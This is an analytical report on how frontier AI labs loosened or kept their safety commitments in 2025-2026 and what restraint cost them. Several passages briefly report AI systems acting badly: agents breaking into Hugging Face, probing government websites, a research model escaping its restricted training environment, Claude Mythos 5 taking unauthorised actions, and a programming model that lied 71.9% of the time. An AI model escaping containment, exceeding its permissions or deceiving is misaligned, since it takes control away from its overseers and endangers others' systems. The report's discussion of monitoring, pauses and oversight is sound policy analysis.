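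Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic thinks only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. Lansing points out that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. Anthropic had some influence over what governments did, though its complaint about them may still be fair.

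In its official post, Anthropic also argued that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. ASL-3 had been practical to meet, but higher levels might not be. It cited RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers when they make a target their top priority. RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. The example somewhat overstates the problem, because even for the whole industry, Anthropic recommends only about Level 4.

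Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed attackers within two years unless it paused, possibly for years, or put so much into security that it had a similar effect. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need such protection in that time. The promise had been a relatively small burden on Anthropic until then, but it was likely to become a very large one.

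Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic did not feel it made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models. He denied that the change was a U-turn.

The official post does not list competition as a reason, and readers could infer it only from the remarks about safeguards that no company can achieve alone. Anthropic was much more open in the introduction to the policy document, where it wrote that a "collective action problem" had driven the change. It said that if careful labs paused while others went ahead, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a problem it expected.

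These explanations are compatible. A lab without rivals could have waited for tests to become clearer, governments to act and security to improve. Anthropic's official reasons explain why the labs had no agreement to slow down together, but Anthropic would not slow down without one because of competition. No single launch by a rival seems to have prompted the decision, since Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, in February 2025.

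### Would a lone pause only help careless rivals?

Anthropic's argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It depends on four claims:

- If Anthropic paused, its rivals would carry on at about the same speed.
- At least some of them are less careful, and they would take the lead.
- Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy.
- By carrying on, Anthropic adds little danger that its rivals would not create anyway.

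Anthropic has long used much the same argument to justify building AI at all. Lansing quotes Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, as saying that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. The journalist Garrison Lovely, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that a lab that believes its presence improves the race can never decide to leave.

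**Does Anthropic add to the race?** Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense to drop out if others were going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". A lab well behind the leaders could plausibly say this, but by the spring of 2026 Mowshowitz judged that Claude was clearly at the frontier. Rivals have to respond to a leading model, and OpenAI reportedly responded in 2022 to mere rumours of Claude. Anthropic's own work also adds danger. In Gan's model of three racing labs, most of the benefit of one lab's restraint comes from removing that lab's own share of the danger.

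The 2024 exception applied only if another lab had crossed the threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can now cross it first, which might add a lot to the risk.

**Would rivals respond to restraint?** Rivals did respond to the first RSP. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies later added similar safeguards against biological weapons. But a lab gives up far less by copying a framework or a safeguard than by joining a pause. No frontier lab has announced a long pause and waited to see whether others would join.

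Karnofsky doesn't expect other AI companies to pause if Anthropic does. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. His argument is plausible, especially when the evidence of danger is ambiguous, but less convincing if a lab can show other companies a model that is obviously dangerous.

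The heads of some rival labs might also prefer to slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. If both men mean it, each lab is partly racing against another that would rather go slower. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a small step towards solving this problem. Amodei (2026) has since argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

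How much the world would lose if Anthropic fell behind depends partly on who took the lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks with conditions for halting development, so losing first place to either would probably do less harm than losing it to a company with no such rules.

Anthropic's argument is also much stronger against an open-ended promise to pause than against a promise to wait for a few months. A lab that stopped for three months could keep studying its best models and would still have something to tell governments about them. After three years, those models would be obsolete. Anthropic could have kept a time-limited promise. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would have been easy to keep, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model.

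Anthropic has a conflict of interest in judging whether to pause, because it earns more if it concludes that pausing is pointless. The people who make that argument often benefit too, since employees own shares and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. They may still be right, but their interest is a good reason for someone else to check the argument. Sharma advises investors to test whether the power to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

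Outside review has helped somewhat. METR, which had access to Anthropic's private data, concluded that the public version of the August risk report understated how much AI progress had sped up. But METR could not publish everything it saw. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic used in November when it decided it had met the research threshold.

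Karnofsky's main reply is that self-interest could distort the old policy as well. He argues that a lab will describe danger more honestly if it faces no penalty under its own rules for doing so. The November decision fits his prediction. Under the old RSP, as staff generally understood it, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed theft or stop. Under the new one, Anthropic could admit that it had met the threshold and keep going. It may have been more honest because the admission had so few consequences, but the old threshold was supposed to make the company stop.

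### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, and of making it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He cites Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI safety and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Habryka also says some employees told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Version 3.0 turned that level of protection into a recommendation for the industry.

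Hubinger's old argument with the critic is better evidence, because anyone can read it. The critic had complained that the RSP was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the promise, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he maintained that he had claimed only that it stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His words allow this reading, but few people would have guessed it at the time.

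Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss objections, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that much of the first RSP, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own. He also accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, but disputed that it had made regulation less likely. He wrote that the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

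Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, but joined Anthropic only in January 2025. He says he never expected them to lead to a large voluntary pause, and always expected the first version to change a lot. He wishes it had sounded less like a unilateral commitment. Even Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent about this.

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged how much governments and other labs would be willing to coordinate by 2026. He thinks the new commitments still have "some heft" because they require more openness about risks and involve outside reviewers.

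Williams and Freund, the GovAI reviewers, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they point out that the exception for careless competitors already made the promise conditional. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. But they fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

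The exception is a weak defence of what Anthropic did, because Anthropic removed the promise before the exception applied. The exception applied only if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards or was about to, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's better defence is that the RSP had always allowed changes and that the company announced this one openly, so it withdrew its promise rather than secretly breaking it. This difference matters little to anyone who had counted on Anthropic to pause even when pausing would hurt the company, because Anthropic withdrew the promise when it expected that keeping it would soon be too damaging.

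The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Habryka calls the old RSP unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz likewise thinks it was better to admit the change early than to ignore the rules later. He no longer accepts the word "commitment" for anything in the new policy and prefers "intention". He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that seriously hurts the company.

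## Have other labs loosened their commitments, and was competition the cause?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, according to a July 2026 review published five months after Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI openly lets some of its safeguards depend on what rivals do. The evidence that competition led the other labs to change their promises is mostly circumstantial, and several labs tightened other rules over the same period.

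### The July 2026 review

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. NPR stations in the United States carried WBUR's broadcast about the review, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied mainly on public documents up to 3 June 2026 and on a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades.

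| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |

The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) got a D- or an F overall and have not published their own frameworks.

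The experts compared each company's current practices with fixed standards, so these grades do not measure whether a company loosened its promises. Anthropic kept its C+ even though it had dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's lower grade may mean little, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute had also added two indicators since the winter, on serious incidents and military use.

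The finding about weaker promises comes instead from written comments, in which the experts said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. A different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. But the finding about pauses depends less on the experts' outlook than the grades do, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks.

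### OpenAI

OpenAI added a clause about competitors when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and doesn't protect it comparably, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk. OpenAI attached four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
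- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but if a rival's safeguards are weak, OpenAI could weaken its own a lot and still meet the condition. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, while a careless rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 55% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might rule out such a large cut, but OpenAI would make that judgment itself.

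The clause is narrower than the exception Anthropic adopted in 2024, which also covered rivals that were only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. Even when it does not use the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create as one of four factors in judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the clause's four conditions to this factor.

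GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies whose frameworks make similar comparisons: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. GovAI thinks it is often appropriate to ask how much a model adds to existing risk.

The clause was apparently still in force in September 2026. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 revision. OpenAI had written in that revision that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so.

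In 2025, OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a danger that its framework must track. According to Fortune (2025), critics objected that this made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics because it could not fully study them without classified information.

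OpenAI made other parts of the framework stricter. It began to require written reports on safeguards and paid more attention to models that might act against the company's wishes while its own staff were using them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, welcomed this but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

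In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High for cyberattack risk. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend (misalignment). The article presents findings by the Midas Project, a group that tracks labs' safety policies. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its safety framework, but it called the wording ambiguous and said the rule covered only models that can also work independently for long periods.

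OpenAI's text partly supports both sides. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High, without mentioning independent work, but the requirement appears in a table row about long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the rule was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

**Stricter rules in 2026.** According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning, and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm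 is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described these rules as part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable, not just a reaction to the breach. The rewrite could therefore make the framework stricter overall, even if it keeps the clause about rivals.

At almost the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assesses catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

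### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has expanded its safety framework to cover harmful manipulation, misalignment and some risky internal uses of its models. But the Future of Life Institute's experts judged that the company had effectively voided the promises to pause that earlier versions contained.

In December 2025, METR still counted Google DeepMind among the six companies with conditions for halting both release and development. The company revised its framework on 17 April 2026. Either that revision weakened the conditions, or the institute's experts read similar wording more strictly than METR had.

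The company may now release a model once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. When judging the risk of misuse, it can consider that rivals already offer equally capable and poorly protected models. The institute complained that outsiders cannot tell which internal body could stop a release over the executives' objections. The framework does not provide for an audit either.

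Gallagher also questions whether Google followed its rules when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems, on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk tests after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied, and later added that Google had cleared the model for release based on extra tests.

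The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the public used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. That would be a lapse in disclosure, though not necessarily in testing.

### Meta

Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a longer document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 7 April 2026. The new framework adds loss of control to the dangers Meta assesses, commits Meta to publishing a report for each major release, and protects employees who report violations. These improvements probably helped Meta rise from sixth to fourth place in the institute's ranking.

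The institute's experts nevertheless found that Meta had backslid on its promises to pause. Under the new framework, Meta rates a model Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it could uniquely make one possible and Meta cannot reduce that risk for the kind of release it plans. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that its model does not meet the second condition if a rival's model could already make the same catastrophe possible.

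Meta publishes numerical thresholds for some tests of hacking ability but none for chemical and biological weapons. Its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether a model is ready. The board oversees compliance, but Meta's framework gives it no stated power over releases.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a different case, because it missed commitments more clearly than it removed them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and follow them. xAI's first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

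That version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified this by saying the rule did not apply to a model for programming. Gallagher objects that dishonesty could be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

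xAI had also left itself a way out. It wrote in its framework that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. It did not specify who would decide this. The institute's experts called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began. It is not on GovAI's list of companies that compare their risks with competitors'.

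### Testing times and staff testimony

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The reports appeared shortly before OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. Competition is an obvious possible reason, since a shorter review gets a model to customers sooner. Another is that OpenAI came to rely more on automated tests, which take less time than experts do. OpenAI says these tests measure only proxies for dangerous abilities, so faster testing could also mean that it learns less about them.

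The institute also found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Such trials are slow, so they are hard to fit into a fast release schedule. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to its internal use of a model. It said outside testers had finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

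The best-known testimony from inside a lab comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of focusing on beating each other. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

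In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to do so later, for example by skipping steps in its oversight of models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify going ahead.

His testimony is credible partly because leaving cost him money. He left after four months, two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. His account is evidence that staff feel pressure to race, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has already lowered a safeguard because of that pressure. Four months is also a short time to see how a company makes such decisions.

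Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who defends Anthropic's rewrite, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" within the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic, where he led safeguards work, is weaker evidence. He resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause. NE Herald's *World in peril* (2026) reports that many commentators suspected compromises on safety, but in his letter he wrote of danger from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI. The commentators were guessing, and the timing alone does not show that the two events had the same cause.

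### How to tell whether competition was the cause

Competition caused a change if the lab would not have made it without rivals. The most convincing evidence would be an internal document, such as a memo ordering staff to shorten a test because a competitor was about to launch, but none of the cases above relies on such a document.

Timing is easier to check but proves little, because labs release models so often that almost any policy change comes soon after a rival's launch. GPT-5.3-Codex, the new Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro all came out in February 2026, before Anthropic published its new policy on the 24th. Karnofsky had already been working towards that rewrite for a year, so the timing of the launches doesn't show that they prompted it.

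A company's stated reasons are better evidence, especially when they are embarrassing. Anthropic gained little by admitting that competition had influenced its decision. OpenAI's clause is also clear evidence, because it would have no purpose without rivals. More flattering explanations, such as OpenAI's for dropping persuasion, need other evidence to support them.

Several other causes could produce the same changes:

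- **Better knowledge.** A lab that has learned more about the dangers should tighten some rules while it loosens others. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it dropped persuasion but began to track AI that improves itself as a separate danger.
- **Unworkable rules.** Some rules would fail even in a market with one lab. Anthropic says this about the strongest security standards, and xAI could say it about applying an honesty test to a programming model.
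- **New laws.** Because California's SB 53 obliges labs to follow their own frameworks, their lawyers have a reason to remove firm promises, although the largest fine is only $1 million per violation.
- **Politics.** In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks. Labs may have concluded that nobody in Washington would punish them for weakening theirs.
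- **Pressure for profit.** Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that labs would discard inconvenient safety policies, because the investors and compute providers who pay for training would not tolerate lost returns. A lab with no rivals would feel some of this pressure too.

These causes are hard to separate in the cases of Google DeepMind and Meta, which both revised their frameworks in April 2026, within two months of Anthropic's change. They may have felt free to weaken their promises because Anthropic had. But deadlines under American and European laws were also approaching, and a large company would normally need more than two months to rewrite such a document.

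Competition should mainly weaken promises that slow a lab down or reduce its sales, such as pauses, and leave alone those that require little, such as reports. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta roughly followed this pattern, weakening their promises to pause while adding reports, reviews or new categories of danger. The pattern fits competition well, but it also fits the pressure for profit and the fear of legal trouble, since a pause is expensive with or without rivals. OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 are an exception, because they use a lot of compute and delayed its research.

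The evidence from military work is also mixed. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. If a lab refuses a defence contract, a rival may take it, but governments also pressed for access and had money to spend. Competition did not remove every restriction, since Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

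| Case | Did the lab loosen or break a commitment? | Evidence that competition was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Yes | Strong: Anthropic gave competition as a reason |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | Yes, under certain conditions | Strong: the clause applies only because of rivals |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Yes | Weak: OpenAI's different explanation is plausible |
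| OpenAI shortens safety reviews | Reportedly | Moderate: speed helps it compete, but automation also saves time |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed | Weak: the dispute is about what the rule meant |
| Google DeepMind weakens its promises to pause | Yes, according to the institute's experts | Moderate: it considers rivals' models, but new laws could explain the change |
| Google updates Deep Think | Disputed | Weak: nothing links the missing report to a rival |
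| Meta weakens its promises to pause | Yes, according to the institute's experts | Weak to moderate: it considers rivals' models, but has many other possible motives |
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes, unless the rule exempted programming models | Weak: xAI may never have treated the rule as firm |
| Four labs accept military work | Yes | Weak to moderate: rivals, governments and money all pushed the same way |

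The two strong cases show that Anthropic and OpenAI changed their written policies because of what competitors might do. Neither shows that a lab removed a safeguard from a particular model in response to a rival's release.

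## What has holding back cost labs in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their written promises because they expected holding back to be expensive if rivals did not do the same. Three cases from 2026 give some idea of the cost so far. Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public for nine weeks. OpenAI twice paused the training of its latest models. Anthropic also refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. In the first two cases, neither company's sales visibly suffered at the time, but a billion-dollar loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

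### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plan to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. A programme called Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The programme began with more than forty companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and Nvidia. By early June, Anthropic had extended it to at least 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

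Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version for everyone, on 9 June. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus, answers instead. Selected organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of these safeguards.

Three days later, the US government prohibited Anthropic from giving either model to anyone who was not a US national, citing national security. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The second interruption was involuntary, but it makes the sales figures easier to interpret, because the public could use a model of this class for only about three days in the second quarter.

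| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Public access to a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | not given | None |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | About three days |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Throughout |

Anthropic grew fastest in the quarter when it sold almost none of its best model to the public, and more slowly once everyone could buy it. Holding the model back presumably did not cause the faster growth. Other factors, such as demand for Anthropic's existing models and the quality of its rivals' models, affected sales much more than the restriction did.

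The restriction could still have cost a lot. Suppose releasing Fable 5 on 7 April would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, which is only a guess. The company took in about $127 million a day that quarter, so over 63 days it would have missed out on about $800 million. Nobody could detect a loss of that size in a quarter when revenue rose by $6.9 billion.

The true cost may have been smaller, because Anthropic might not have been able to serve everyone who wanted the model. Industry estimates put Mythos at about eight trillion parameters, and a model that large needs a lot of compute to answer each request. Anthropic was so short of compute in the third quarter that it paid extra for short-term rentals. If it was already short in April, serving Mythos to the public would have taken chips away from customers of its other models. That would also make the decision to hold Mythos back weaker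 evidence of sacrifice, since a lab with too few chips has a commercial reason to limit access.

Customers who could not get Mythos also had no better model to switch to. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Mythos came first, followed by Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 and then two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A lab with a clear lead can wait without losing many customers, as Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race would predict. But Anthropic did give the French company Mistral an opening, and Mistral began developing a model for European banks that had failed to get access to Mythos.

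Anthropic also got some valuable publicity among potential customers. Within hours of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in financial executives to warn them about Mythos, and several of the largest American banks began testing it at the two officials' urging. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

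Some outsiders thought the danger from Mythos was exaggerated. One security researcher pointed out that nearly all the successful attacks in Anthropic's own tests on a simplified imitation of the Firefox browser relied on the same two bugs. In another test, eight open models, one of them very small, also identified one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws within two weeks of the limited release. The model was clearly useful for security work, even if Anthropic overstated its lead over other models.

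The programme had other costs that do not appear as lost sales. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. Those engineers would otherwise have been building products. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic included it in every subscription plan until the 19th, and afterwards only in the more expensive ones. Anthropic may have given up some income to win back customers annoyed by the June withdrawal, though companies also run such promotions for ordinary commercial reasons.

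Anthropic's nine-week delay may have done little for safety. A few people in a private online chat group reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Glasswing's first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, but the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos discovered had been fixed by September. Checking and repairing software still depends largely on human engineers, who would have needed a much longer delay to catch up.

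### OpenAI's training pauses

News coverage often linked OpenAI's August pause to the Critical rating it gave its model Astra for cyberattack risk. SmarterX, for example, reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run after early evidence that Astra might cross that threshold. OpenAI confirmed that it held back the run but gave a different order of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
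|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and holds back larger runs for longer. |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra and pauses some work on the model. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run. |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical. |
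| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra. |
| 20 September | A research model escapes from a restricted training environment. |
| About 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models again. |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training. |

On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it attributed the two-week pause to the break-in alone, and said it had delayed the larger runs while it set higher security standards for their training environments. OpenAI restarted the largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical, so the final rating cannot have prompted the slowdown.

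OpenAI has not said when it first held back that run. The hold lasted at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August, and more than a month if it began soon after the break-in. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold.

The September pause was shorter. OpenAI stopped training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to an Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. But OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a separate escape on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. A research model had found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet.

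OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The pause therefore had some benefit for other companies, which could update their own software. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

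On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules. But about two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Nolan writes, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

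The two labs' pauses probably overlapped, so neither fell as far behind as it would have by pausing alone. They had not coordinated, and Anthropic was publicly arguing that it did not need to slow down at about the time it was slowing down. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra came out, so customers could soon compare the two models.

OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters, but customers could keep using the models it already sold. They had to wait longer for Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much longer. The planned release date was unclear when the company announced the slowdown on 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

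Once customers had Astra, its safeguards could interrupt their work. If monitoring flags a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. But if a company has connected Astra to its own software, the task stops, Axios reports. False alarms are therefore more disruptive for businesses that have automated their work. OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for the extra compute that monitoring uses in its research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At a 20% overhead, monitoring $100 million of inference would cost OpenAI about $20 million.

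The delay to Astra almost certainly cost OpenAI much less than $3.2 billion in third-quarter sales. That figure is a crude ceiling. OpenAI's revenue grew by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters. If Astra earned all of that increase in its 28 days on sale, launching it 27 days earlier, on 7 August, would have brought in about $3.2 billion more at the same daily rate. But other products contributed to the growth, and Astra was probably not ready on 7 August.

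OpenAI could survive even a $3.2 billion loss. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). If most of that is cash, the company could keep spending at this rate for almost three years, and the loss would shorten that by less than a month.

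The pauses might also have hurt OpenAI later. The large runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, and the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, disappointed many users when it was released on 17 November. OpenAI's revenue had grown by half in the third quarter, but at the end of November its annual rate was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. The timing alone does not establish that the summer's pauses caused the slowdown.

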